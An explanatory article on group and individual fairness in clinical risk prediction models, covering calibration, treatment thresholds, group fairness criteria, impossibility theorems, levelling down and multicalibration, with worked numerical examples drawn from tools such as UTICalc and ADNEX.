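# Group fairness and individual fairness in personalised clinical prediction

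## Clinical risk prediction and the two questions about its fairness

Group fairness and individual fairness are two standards for judging clinical prediction models, the rules and algorithms that use a patient's data to estimate the probability of a disease or other outcome. Group fairness covers any criterion that compares averages or error rates between groups of patients, such as women and men. Individual fairness requires that patients who are similar for the task at hand receive similar treatment.

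Diagnostic prediction models estimate whether a patient has a condition now, and prognostic models estimate whether the patient will develop one. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) mentions a diagnostic deep-learning model for detecting atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from heart tracings with a normal rhythm. It also mentions a prognostic regression model that estimates the risk of a permanent stoma after surgery for an obstructing cancer of the left colon. Both models produce a risk score, a probability between 0 and 1, and someone then has to decide what to do with it.

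### From past patients to a decision

UTICalc, a calculator that doctors use for feverish children under two, shows the steps. It estimates the risk of a urinary tract infection. Confirming such an infection takes a urine sample, children this young cannot give one on demand, and the quick way to get it is a catheter, which is uncomfortable. A doctor therefore wants to know beforehand how likely an infection is. Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, describe the version of 2022. Its developers took the health records of past patients and coded six yes-or-no facts about each child: whether the child was under 12 months old, was a girl or an uncircumcised boy, had a fever above 39°C, had no other source of fever, had been feverish for 48 hours or more, and had had a urinary infection before. They then fitted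 a logistic regression, a formula of the form

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₆x₆))

Here p is the risk score, each x is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the b's are weights. Fitting the model means choosing the weights that make the past patients' outcomes most probable. The same formula is then used to calculate a new child's score from their answers. Six yes-or-no answers allow 64 combinations, so the calculator can give at most 64 different scores, and all children with the same six answers get the same score even if they differ in other ways.

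To decide on treatment from a risk score, doctors need a treatment threshold, the score at or above which they offer treatment or further testing. UTICalc has two thresholds. If the score is 2% or more, the recommendation is to take a urine sample by catheter. A second model then adds the urine results, and if its score is 5% or more, the recommendation is to start antibiotics.

Once a threshold is set, a model can miss patients who have the condition or flag patients who do not. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, which is about 96% for UTICalc at the 2% threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of patients without the condition whom the model flags, here about 65%. About 7% of feverish children under two who come to emergency departments have a urinary infection. Among 1,000 such children, roughly 70 would have an infection, and the calculator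 would flag about 67 of them. It would also flag about 605 of the 930 who have none. The developers accepted this many needless catheters because they wanted a screening test that misses very few infections.

The right threshold for treatment depends on how bad the two errors are, and Van Calster and colleagues insist that this is a medical judgement, which no statistical optimum can replace. Suppose that treating a patient who has the condition brings a benefit B, and treating one who does not brings a harm H. At a risk of p, treatment has an expected net benefit of pB − (1 − p)H, which is positive when p exceeds H / (B + H). ADNEX, a model fitted to data from 5,909 patients, estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which surgeons can use to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Experts often recommend a threshold of 10%, which implies that B is nine times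 H, or that it is acceptable to perform advanced surgery on up to nine women with benign tumours for every woman with a malignant one. But clinicians from different countries choose thresholds from 5%, where B is 19 times H, to 40%, where B is 1.5 times H. A woman with an estimated risk of 20% would therefore have advanced surgery under some of these thresholds and conservative surgery under others, even if all the clinicians agreed on her risk.

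All this assumes that the scores are calibrated, so that they can be read as actual risks. If a calibrated model gives a group of people a 20% risk of diabetes, 20 in every 100 of them should develop it (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025, *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*). A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. When ADNEX scores a randomly chosen woman with a malignant tumour and another with a benign one, it gives the woman with the malignant tumour the higher score in about 91% of cases. This figure is called the AUROC, and 50% would be no better than chance. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every score by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, although no woman would then reach the threshold for advanced surgery. Calibration can also fail in opposite directions for different groups. The Framingham Offspring Risk Score,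 an American model for type 2 diabetes, overestimated the risk of White patients and underestimated that of Black patients.

### What "personalised" can mean

"Personalised" and "precision" medicine can mean several different things. In the loosest sense, a prediction is personalised when a model for the whole population uses more facts about the patient. SCORE2, a European model of ten-year cardiovascular risk, gives separate estimates for women and men and for four regions of the continent. The 2018 version of UTICalc used five yes-or-no predictors, which divided children into 32 possible groups, and the 2022 version has 64. However finely a model divides patients, its estimate for each one is still based on what happened to other people.

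Krikella and Dubin (2026), in *A general mixture loss function to optimize a personalized predictive model*, use "personalized" in a stricter sense, to mean that each patient gets a separate model fitted only to similar patients. The procedure first measures how similar the new patient is to everyone in the existing data. Krikella and Dubin use cosine similarity, which treats each patient's data as an arrow in a space with one dimension per predictor and compares the directions of the arrows. The procedure then keeps a set number of the most similar patients and fits the model to them alone. This can improve predictions. In *Personalized Mortality Prediction Driven by Electronic Medical Data and a Patient Similarity Metric*, a logistic regression for predicting death reached an AUROC of 0.810 when it used all 15,649 available patients and 0.830 when it used only the 5,000 most similar.

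The gain is modest. Smaller groups of more similar patients tend to improve the ranking of patients but can worsen calibration. In *A Personalized Predictive Model That Jointly Optimizes Discrimination and Calibration*, Krikella and Dubin (2025) proposed choosing a group size that balances the two. Their later simulations led them to recommend searching for the best size between 20% and 70% of the training data. At the upper end, the group includes most of the patients in the data. A model of this kind already contains a measure of similarity between people, which its builders chose because it helps prediction. That measure may not be suitable for deciding who deserves the same treatment.

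Personalisation can also apply to the decision rather than the prediction. Anderson and colleagues lay out the care of a feverish child as a decision tree, with branches for each choice (catheter or none, antibiotics or none) and each possible outcome. Every end point has a utility, a number for how good or bad it is. The tree selects the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. In principle, this lets two patients with the same risk score receive different treatment for a good reason. Someone who dreads a missed cancer more than an unnecessary operation has a larger B relative to H, and so a lower threshold. In the UTICalc tree, however, the utilities come from what an insurer or patient might pay for each course of events, so the recommendation depends on the child's estimated risk and not on the family's preferences.

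### The group question and the individual question

One can ask whether any of these models serves different groups of patients equally well. The groups are defined by protected attributes, the characteristics people use to assess unfair treatment. *What is Fair?* (Gao, Chou and colleagues, 2024) lists those that health researchers commonly use: age, race, sex, disability, marital status, national origin and socioeconomic status. The law protects different attributes in different places, and in medicine some of these attributes also track biological differences that rightly affect a prediction.

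An American model for predicting patients' future health needs, which Obermeyer and colleagues examined in 2019, brought the group question to prominence. The model used the cost of care as a proxy for the need for care. Because Black patients had had poorer access to care, less had been spent on them, and the model underestimated how ill they were. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026), in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, note that the model performed well overall and that the fault went undetected until after it was in use. In their view, a fairness metric that does not depend on the recorded outcomes being valid might have exposed the fault during development.

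The individual question is whether the model treats a given patient fairly, and a good answer to the group question may not answer it. UTICalc is an example. Its first version included race as a predictor, and the 2022 version replaced race with the child's earlier infections and the duration of the fever. The new version was clearly fairer by a standard group test, which requires equal sensitivity among Black and other children. Anderson and colleagues then ran both versions through their decision tree and compared the recommendations child by child. The overall rate of catheterisation hardly changed, but about a quarter of the children (77 of 292) got different advice. Among 112 Black children, 27 gained a recommendation for a catheter and 7 lost one, against the general direction of their group. Among 180 other children, 8 gained one and 35 lost one.

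Some of these changes may well be improvements, since the newer version uses more of each child's medical history. Anderson and colleagues found no significant change in overall expected utility or in the difference between the groups. But these results are averages, so the parents of any one of those 77 children cannot learn from them whether the old or the new advice was right for their child, or whether a very similar child got the opposite advice.

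### What researchers measure

Published work deals overwhelmingly with the group question. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness*, classified 467 papers on fairness in medical AI, including work on scans and clinical notes as well as risk scores. Of these, 435 (93.1%) addressed group fairness and 20 (4.3%) addressed individual fairness. Only eight papers, fewer than 2% of the total, tested whether similar patients got similar outputs. Seven of the 20 used counterfactual measures, which test whether a prediction would stay the same if, for example, the patient's sex were different.

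Research on repairing biased models relies even more heavily on group metrics. In *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues (2026) reviewed 35 studies that tried to reduce bias in clinical algorithms. All 35 measured success with group metrics, and none used an individual or counterfactual metric. Most (86%) reported that their method had worked, but only as measured by group metrics. The finding is somewhat weaker because the search ended in November 2022 and targeted work on racial and ethnic bias, which concerns groups by definition.

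The literature on clinical prediction models contains few individual fairness metrics. Matos and colleagues searched it for fairness metrics, whether or not they were widely used, and found 61 group metrics and two individual ones across 42 papers. (A preprint of the review, by Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2025), *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI*, counted 62 metrics in 41 papers, again with two individual ones.) Both individual metrics are for survival analysis, which models the time until an event such as death, and neither checks predictions against what happened to the patients. Matos and colleagues rate both as inadvisable until they are properly validated for health care. The count excludes causal notions of fairness that need counterfactual predictions, so alternatives to group comparison are a little less scarce than two in 63 suggests.

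The reviewers broadly agree on why group metrics are used more than individual ones. Gadhoumi and colleagues think group metrics prevail because they are established, easy to interpret and in line with what regulators ask for, but warn that they may miss inequities within a group. Matos and colleagues call individual metrics difficult and sometimes controversial to put into practice, and cite an earlier review that found only six uses of them in health care. Chakradeo and colleagues find individual fairness attractive where the law restricts the collection of data on ethnicity, as in Denmark, because it can work without protected attributes. It then depends heavily on how well the measure of similarity captures what matters. Liu and colleagues attribute the neglect of individual fairness partly to the fact that policymakers and health managers think in terms of populations, whereas clinical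 ethics concerns the individual patient. They add that precision medicine makes the focus on individual patients harder to ignore.

Medicine has not dealt adequately with the question of group fairness. Of the 435 papers on group fairness in the review by Liu and colleagues, only 14 considered calibration. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2025) examined 45 highly cited papers on models for cardiovascular disease and COVID-19, none of which evaluated a fairness metric. The papers fairly often compared a model's performance between sexes or races, but they seldom discussed what a difference would mean for fairness. Of the 14 cardiovascular papers with data on race or ethnicity, 13 drew more than half of their participants from a single group, which can leave too few patients in the other groups to estimate the model's errors reliably.

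## What group fairness secures for a patient and what it leaves open

Gao and colleagues sort most group criteria into three families, which compare the share of each group that a model selects, the model's error rates in each group, or what a given risk score means in each group. A more recent criterion compares how much the model benefits each group.

### Four group criteria

In the formulas below, A is a patient's group and S is their risk score. D is 1 if the score reaches the treatment threshold and 0 otherwise. Y is 1 if the patient has or develops the condition and 0 otherwise. P(D = 1 | A = a) is the share of patients in group a whose scores reach the threshold.

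Statistical parity holds when a model selects the same share of every group:

P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b)

Statistical parity protects a patient from belonging to a group that the model selects far less often than other groups. It doesn't use the outcome Y, so the check works even when the records of who was ill are unreliable. Health researchers seldom use it, because many conditions are more common in some groups than in others. Multiple sclerosis, for example, is more common in women, and a model that selected equal shares of women and men would have to ignore a real difference in risk. Statistical parity can still be used to probe a model for differences between groups. Gao and colleagues describe a study of heart failure that compared how often models rated patients from different ethnic groups as likely to die in hospital or to stay long. The rates differed, especially in models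 without data on patients' social circumstances, and adding those data made the models fairer without reducing overall accuracy.

Equalised odds holds when sensitivity and the false-positive rate are both the same in every group:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)

When error rates are equal across groups, a patient is no more likely to have an illness missed, or to get a false alarm, because of their group. When missing a case is much worse than a false alarm, researchers often require only equal sensitivity, which they call equal opportunity. Both errors mattered in rapid COVID-19 screening in emergency departments, because a missed infection could leave a patient without proper monitoring and a false alarm meant needless testing.

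Calibration within groups holds when a score matches the observed risk in each group separately:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s, for every score s and every group a

Calibration within groups protects patients from a score that means a different actual risk in their group than in others. If a model underestimates one group's risks, as the Framingham diabetes score did for Black patients, members of that group reach a given threshold only at a higher actual risk than other patients.

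None of these formulas measures whether patients end up better off. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, start from a standard measure of a model's clinical value, its net benefit:

NB = (TP − t/(1 − t) × FP) / N

TP is the number of treated patients who have the condition, FP is the number of treated patients who do not, N is the size of the group and t is the treatment threshold. The factor t/(1 − t) is the ratio of harm to benefit implied by the threshold, and equals one third when t is 25%.

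Net benefit is a poor basis for comparing groups. A policy of treating nobody scores 0 everywhere, although it leaves more untreated illness in a group where the condition is common. Subgroup net benefit corrects for this:

sNB = 1 − π + λ × NB

Here π is the share of the group with the condition, and λ runs from 0 for a useless treatment to 1 for a fully effective one. A group with a value of 1 carries no burden from the condition. In a group with a value of 0, everyone has the condition and nobody gets treatment.

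Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues applied the measure to a model of five-year diabetes risk, using data on about 478,000 people in UK Biobank, a large British research database. People with a risk of 15% or more would join a lifestyle programme that prevents 58% of cases, so λ was 0.58. With no programme, subgroup net benefit per 10,000 people was 9,801 for White participants and 9,380 for Asian participants. Using a model that included ethnicity raised these figures to 9,808 and 9,435, which narrowed the gap by 48. A model without ethnicity underestimated Asian participants' risk, and their net benefit rose by 23 instead of 55.

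### What a comparison between groups can reveal

A hospital that has scores, outcomes and group labels on file can check statistical parity, equalised odds and calibration with simple arithmetic. Subgroup net benefit also needs agreed values for t and λ. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* (Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which developers draw many random resamples of their patients, calculate the chosen metric in each resample for one group and for everyone else, and subtract one median from the other. When deciding whether to correct a difference, developers should consider its size, how many patients it affects and how serious the consequences are, as well as its statistical significance.

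The other argument for group criteria is that some bias is visible only across many patients. Any imperfect model misses some ill patients, so one missed diagnosis is much weaker evidence of unfairness than a higher rate of missed diagnoses among thousands of Black patients. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (Grote and Keeling, 2022) discusses an example from knee arthritis. Doctors grade its severity from X-rays on a scale that researchers developed in the 1960s in a White British population. In the United States, Black patients report more pain than White patients, and the grades account for only a small part of the difference. An algorithm trained on X-rays and pain reports from a more diverse group of patients accounted for much more of it. This suggests, though it does not prove, that the old scale misses physical causes of pain. A doctor who saw one patient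 with severe pain and a mild grade would have had little reason to suspect the scale.

These checks depend on what hospitals record. Hoche and colleagues built their procedure around a model that warns of circulatory failure in intensive care. They could compare women with men, but could not look for bias by ethnicity or income because their data included neither. Sensitivity is also meaningful only if the records correctly show who was ill. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022) used X-rays that a computer program had labelled from radiologists' written reports. In an earlier comparison with radiologists' own labels, the program's F1 score, a combined measure of missed and false labels, was only 54% for the label "no finding".

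### Equal shares of the wrong patients

A model can satisfy statistical parity and still give individuals an obvious reason to complain, even when the records are perfect. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) illustrates this with three cases from recruitment and advertising, each with a clinical counterpart.

In a case called "reduced utility", a sign that picks out the strongest candidates in one group picks out weaker ones in another. Suppose a clinic can offer a heart scan to 10% of its women and 10% of its men, and ranks patients by chest pain. If the women at highest risk mostly report breathlessness instead, the clinic scans equal shares of women and men but misses many of the women who most need a scan. The error comes from ignoring sex, so deleting sex from the model would not help.

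In the "self-fulfilling prophecy", someone deliberately selects unsuitable members of a group to justify excluding the group later. A hospital might offer places on a rehabilitation programme to equal shares of two groups, but in one group choose the patients least able to complete it. That group's poor results would then look like a reason to offer it fewer places, and this could happen whether the hospital chose those patients maliciously or carelessly.

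The remaining case is "subset targeting", which is possible because parity for a whole group does not imply parity for its parts. A screening service could invite equal shares of women and men, but pick women who live near the clinic and men who live hours away. The invitations would satisfy statistical parity, but most of the people who attended would be women.

All three cases concern statistical parity, and other criteria would detect the unfairness in some of them. Comparing sensitivity, for instance, would reveal it at the heart clinic, where the method finds a smaller share of the ill women than of the ill men. But a model can meet all four criteria and still be unfair between individuals.

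### Two hospitals with the same model

Imagine two groups of 400 patients. Half of each group attends hospital A and half attends hospital B. At each hospital, half of each group's patients have a true risk of 0.3 and half have a true risk of 0.1. (In practice nobody can observe a patient's true risk, but the example needs it.) Hospital A has a blood test that distinguishes the two kinds of patient, so its patients get their true risk as their score. Hospital B lacks the test, and the model gives all its patients the average, 0.2. Both hospitals treat at a threshold of 0.25. In each group, the result is:

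| Hospital | Patients | True risk | Score | Treatment | Patients with the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Yes | 30 |
| A | 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | No | 10 |
| B | 100 | 0.3 | 0.2 | No | 30 |
| B | 100 | 0.1 | 0.2 | No | 10 |

All the following figures are the same in both groups. The hospitals treat 100 of the 400 patients in each group, or 25%. Of the 80 patients with the condition, 30 get treatment, so sensitivity is 37.5%. Of the 320 without it, 70 get treatment, so the false-positive rate is 21.9%. Calibration is perfect, because 30% of patients with a score of 0.3 have the condition, as do 20% of those with 0.2 and 10% of those with 0.1. Net benefit is (30 − 70/3) / 400, or about 0.017, and subgroup net benefit is 0.80 + 0.017λ.

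Yet a patient with a risk of 0.3 gets treatment at hospital A but not at hospital B. Individual fairness would rule this out if similarity were measured by true risk. Comparing the groups cannot reveal the problem, because the disadvantage falls equally on both.

An auditor who compared the hospitals instead would find the problem, because sensitivity would be 75% at A and 0% at B. But someone has to think of making that comparison, and calibration would still be perfect at each hospital. The obvious response is to check many more subgroups, though how far that can go is a separate question.

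Calibrated scores that carry little information are a common problem in real data. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, trained a model to predict readmission within 30 days at Stanford's hospitals. Its calibration errors were small in every ethnic group, but its AUROC was 0.78 for Asian patients, 0.71 for White patients and 0.66 for Black patients. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) reports that scores tend to be less extreme for a group whose outcomes are harder to predict, so fewer of its members reach the top of a list from which doctors select by risk. If hospital B served mostly one group, its patients' disadvantage would appear as a gap between groups, and the standard checks would detect it.

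### When groups differ in risk

Conversely, a model can treat every patient exactly according to their risk and still fail most group criteria. Suppose each patient's score is their true risk and the threshold is again 0.25, but high-risk patients make up half of group P and only a quarter of group Q.

| | Group P | Group Q |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a risk of 0.3 | 200 | 100 |
| Patients with a risk of 0.1 | 200 | 300 |
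| Patients with the condition | 80 | 60 |
| Share treated | 50% | 25% |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 43.8% | 20.6% |
| Share of treated patients who have the condition | 30% | 30% |
| Net benefit | 0.033 | 0.017 |
| Subgroup net benefit | 0.80 + 0.033λ | 0.85 + 0.017λ |

Patients with the same risk get the same treatment, and the scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups. But sensitivity is much lower in Q, because half of Q's cases (30 of 60) occur among its many low-risk patients, compared with a quarter of P's (20 of 80).

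Better modelling could remove this conflict only by making prediction nearly perfect. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a model can meet three requirements at once only if it predicts perfectly or the condition being predicted is equally common in both groups. The scores must be calibrated within each group, and the average score must be the same in both groups among patients with the condition and also among patients without it. The requirements on average scores are versions of equal sensitivity and equal false-positive rates that do not depend on a threshold.

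The proof is short enough to follow with the numbers above. If scores are calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of its members who have the condition. Let x be the average score of patients without the condition and y the average score of patients with it, and suppose that both averages are the same in P and Q. Then:

320x + 80y = 80 (group P)

340x + 60y = 60 (group Q)

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so everyone without the condition must score 0 and everyone with it must score 1. If the condition were equally common in the two groups, the equations would be identical and would have many solutions. A model can meet all three fairness conditions even approximately only if it predicts almost perfectly or the condition is almost equally common in the two groups. Statistical parity also conflicts with calibration here, since calibrated scores must average 0.20 in P and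 0.15 in Q.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found a similar result for decisions made at a threshold. If p is the share of a group with the condition and PPV is the share of its flagged members who have it, then

false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

In P this gives 0.25 × 2.33 × 0.75, or 43.8%, and in Q 0.176 × 2.33 × 0.50, or 20.6%. If two groups have the same PPV but different p, they cannot have both the same sensitivity and the same false-positive rate unless the flags are never wrong. Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists had found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk far more often than White defendants, and its developer replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims could be true because the reoffending rates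 in the data were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants.

Even when a test has the same error rates in two groups, its results can mean different things for patients in each group. Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, take a test that correctly identifies 80% of patients with a condition and 80% of those without it. In a group where 20% have the condition, half of the patients with a positive result have it. In a group where 30% have the condition, about 63% of those with a positive result have it. For positive and negative results to mean the same in both groups, the false-positive rate in the second group would have to rise from 20% to about 39%.

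The patients in Q may have no complaint. Paulus and Kent distinguish decisions where doctor and patient both want an accurate forecast from decisions where patients have an interest in a particular score. When doctors weigh a treatment's benefits against its harms, a low-risk patient in Q gains nothing from a falsely high score. When doctors ration organs or intensive-care beds, every candidate would like to rank higher, so a claim about fair shares between groups makes more sense. On this view, the unequal sensitivity between P and Q is not unjust if everyone who would benefit from treatment can get it.

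Even so, group P has more illness, possibly because of deprivation or poor earlier care. Subgroup net benefit reflects this better than error rates do. The model handles each patient correctly and narrows the gap, since P gains twice as much from it as Q. But even with a fully effective treatment, P ends worse off, at 0.833 against Q's 0.867.

### Levelling down

The hospital could still force the error rates of P and Q to be equal. The way to do this with the highest total net benefit is to treat 78% of P's high-risk patients, chosen by lottery, along with all of Q's high-risk patients and 17% of Q's low-risk patients. Both groups then have a sensitivity of 58.5% and a false-positive rate of 34.1%. About 44 people in P lose a treatment they could expect to benefit from, and about 51 people in Q get a treatment they could expect to do more harm than good. Net benefit falls from 0.033 to 0.026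 in P and from 0.017 to −0.009 in Q, where treating nobody would now be better.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use "levelling down" to mean achieving equality by making every group worse off, or by bringing better-served groups down to the level of the others. They imagine a lung cancer risk model that misses more cancers in Black patients than in White patients. Developers can first flag more borderline Black patients, which finds more cancers but also leads to more needless scans. At some point, flagging more would cause too many needless scans, and a gap remains. Developers can then close it only by flagging fewer borderline White patients, which misses more cancers in White patients without benefiting any Black patient.

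Standard methods tend towards this result because they equalise groups while reducing overall accuracy as little as possible. Predictions are least certain for borderline patients, so changing those decisions reduces accuracy only slightly. Closing a gap with the least loss of accuracy therefore means changing some borderline decisions in both groups, upwards in one and downwards in the other. A narrower gap does not by itself show that the worse-served patients gained, but researchers often report only the gap and not the level in each group, so they can easily overlook the loss to the group whose decisions moved downwards.

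Clinical evidence suggests that the problem is widespread. Pfohl and colleagues tested 25 combinations of database, outcome and protected attribute, training models with increasingly heavy penalties for differences between groups. Performance within groups fell in almost every combination. In predicting readmission, one penalty nearly eliminated the differences in scores between age groups, but the model became much worse at ranking patients in every age group. In another case, a heavy penalty for unequal treatment of women and men slightly widened the difference it targeted.

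Zhang and colleagues found the same on chest X-rays. Three methods achieved equalised odds when the penalty was large enough, but ranking and calibration both became much worse. For the worst-served group, no method did better than balancing the numbers of patients from each group in the training data. The loss of performance can be smaller. In *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (2026), bias correction slightly reduced the differences in sensitivity on chest X-rays, and performance fell more on a set of brain-tumour scans than on the X-rays.

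As an extreme case, Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues' diabetes study included a policy of sending a random 5% of people to the lifestyle programme. This policy satisfies statistical parity and equalised odds, because the share treated, the sensitivity and the false-positive rate are all 5% in every group. It also narrowed the gap in subgroup net benefit between White and Asian participants by 25 per 10,000, about half as much as the real model did, but it did so by harming both groups, mostly through needless referrals.

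Levelling down also occurs outside research settings, although the clearest example is not medical. After a legal settlement, Meta changed how it delivers advertisements for opportunities such as jobs, aiming to reduce differences between the groups of people who see them. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the measured differences fell, but that the change also raised advertisers' costs and reduced the number of people who saw the advertisements.

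A loss to a better-served group is levelling down only if nobody else gains from it. If a clinic has a fixed number of scans, giving one group fewer leaves more for another. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues examined this trade-off for lung cancer screening limited to 3% of the population. Changing the thresholds to favour the most deprived fifth of people could raise that group's net benefit by up to 4.2 per 10,000, while lowering net benefit for the whole population by at most 0.8. Mittelstadt and colleagues think losses that help nobody can rarely be justified in medicine. They still regard group measures as useful warnings, but think it is dangerous to use them to choose which model to deploy.

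As an alternative, they propose a minimum standard for every group, such as a lowest acceptable sensitivity. Developers would have to improve the model for any group below the minimum and would have no reason to make it worse for the others. Hoche and colleagues describe a similar choice between minimising the gap and doing the best for the worst-off group, and prefer to focus on the worst-off group when it is large or at high risk of serious complications. Grote and Keeling go further and defend some gaps. They suppose that the knee-pain algorithm is more accurate for Black patients than for White ones, which would violate the usual criteria. In their view, a hospital may still use it if the final diagnoses are fair, because doctors make those diagnoses and can compensate for the algorithm's weaknesses. This condition is demanding because doctors would need to know where the algorithm is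 weak, and they can add biases of their own.

Minimum standards avoid the waste of levelling down, but they still apply to group averages. In the two-hospital example, both groups would meet any minimum for sensitivity up to 37.5%, even though hospital B treated none of its high-risk patients.

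## Extending group guarantees to many overlapping subgroups

An auditor who compared the two hospitals would have found the fault at hospital B. Other faults affect only people with a particular combination of attributes, such as Black women, and an auditor who checks sex and race separately can miss them.

### Combinations that single attributes hide

Suppose a clinic has 100 Black women, 100 Black men, 100 White women and 100 White men, and its model selects all the Black men and all the White women for a heart scan. The model has selected half of each sex and half of each race, which satisfies statistical parity for both. If heart disease is equally common in all four combinations, sensitivity and the false-positive rate are also 50% for each sex and each race. Yet no Black women or White men get a scan. This adapts a non-clinical example from *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns,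 Neel and colleagues, 2017), whose title compares the problem to drawing electoral districts so that one side wins.

Differences in accuracy can also average out within a group. *Representational ethical model calibration* (Carruthers, Straw and colleagues, 2022) points out that a model's average accuracy for women may match its accuracy for men even if the model is unusually accurate for young women and unusually inaccurate for elderly women.

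In real models, the differences between combinations are less stark. *One Size Fits None* (Roller, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) tested a model that predicts death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care. It used the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a model finds most of the patients who die and flags few who survive. The area was 0.61 for all patients, 0.57 for women, 0.45 for Black patients and 0.36 for Black women. Part of the drop may come from the measure, which tends to be lower where deaths are rarer, as 9% of Black patients died compared with 13% overall. The model's worse performance for Black patients than for White patients was statistically significant, but the difference between women and men was not.

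The best-known evidence on combinations of groups comes from chest X-rays. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on three American collections, with 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. They measured underdiagnosis, the share of ill patients whom a model wrongly labelled as having no disease. In the one collection that recorded ethnicity and insurance, underdiagnosis was more common among women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. It was often even more common among patients who belonged to two of these groups. The models missed disease more often in Hispanic women than in White women, and most often in patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. The pattern differed in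 another collection, where the models missed more disease in men and in patients over 80, although the figure for the over-80s came from a very small sample.

Newer models have the same weakness. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, examined a model trained on X-rays paired with their written reports, without diagnostic labels. On 666 X-rays that three radiologists had also read, the model was about as accurate as the radiologists, but its underdiagnosis rates differed more between groups than theirs did. The gap was especially large between Black women and White men.

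The natural remedy is to check combinations of attributes as well as single ones. But no imperfect model could be fair to every possible set of patients, because the patients whose illness it missed are themselves a set, and its sensitivity in that set is zero. Kearns and colleagues conclude that developers should check a large but structured collection of subgroups, defined from patients' attributes without knowing whom the model will get wrong.

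### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, apply this idea to calibration. A model is multicalibrated if it is approximately calibrated in every subgroup in a specified collection C:

| P(Y = 1 | S = s, patient in G) − s | ≤ α, for every subgroup G in C and every score s

Here α is the tolerance, such as 0.01. (The full definition uses patients' true risks in place of outcomes and exempts up to a share α of each subgroup from the requirement.) The subgroups can overlap, so one patient may belong to the subgroups of women, women over 60 and smokers with diabetes. The subgroups need not involve protected attributes. For example, C could contain every subgroup defined by up to four recorded facts.

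As at hospital B, a model can be calibrated and still give everyone the average risk. Once C includes the high-risk patients as a subgroup, the model has to distinguish them from the others. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of Tay-Sachs disease, an inherited disorder that is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. Multicalibration requires a genetic testing company to predict accurately within both populations, even if more Ashkenazi customers get false alarms as a result. The company should not lower its Ashkenazi customers' scores to equalise error rates, or base a score on Ashkenazi ancestry alone.

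The algorithm for this can start from any existing model, or from one that gives every patient a score of 0.5. It selects the patients in one subgroup in C whose scores fall in a narrow band, such as women over 60 with scores between 0.15 and 0.25. It subtracts their average score from the share of them who had the condition. If the difference exceeds the tolerance in either direction, it adds the difference to each of their scores, keeping every score between 0 and 1. It then moves on to the next band or subgroup. Because subgroups overlap, correcting one can create errors in another, so the algorithm keeps going through the collection until it finds no error larger than the tolerance.

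This process has to end, because each correction makes the model more accurate. Suppose the patients in a set have true risks r and scores s, and their mean error, the average of r − s, is e. Adding e to a patient's score changes the squared error to

(r − s − e)² = (r − s)² − 2e(r − s) + e²

Averaged over the set, r − s equals e, so the last two terms come to −2e² + e², or −e², and the mean squared error in the set falls by e². The mean squared error of the whole model falls by P × e², where P is the set's share of all patients. A model that starts by giving everyone 0.5 has a mean squared error of at most 0.25, measured against true risks. If every corrected set contains at least 1% of patients and is off by at least 0.05 on average, each correction reduces the model's error by at least 0.01 × 0.05², or 0.000025, so there can be at most 10,000 corrections.

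In the two-hospital example, the high-risk patients at hospital B made up a quarter of each group and had scores of 0.2 instead of 0.3. Correcting these scores reduces the mean squared error by 0.25 × 0.01, or 0.0025, which is half of the model's total error. Lowering the scores of the low-risk patients at hospital B from 0.2 to 0.1 removes the other half. Hospital B would then treat its high-risk patients, which would double both sensitivity and net benefit in each group.

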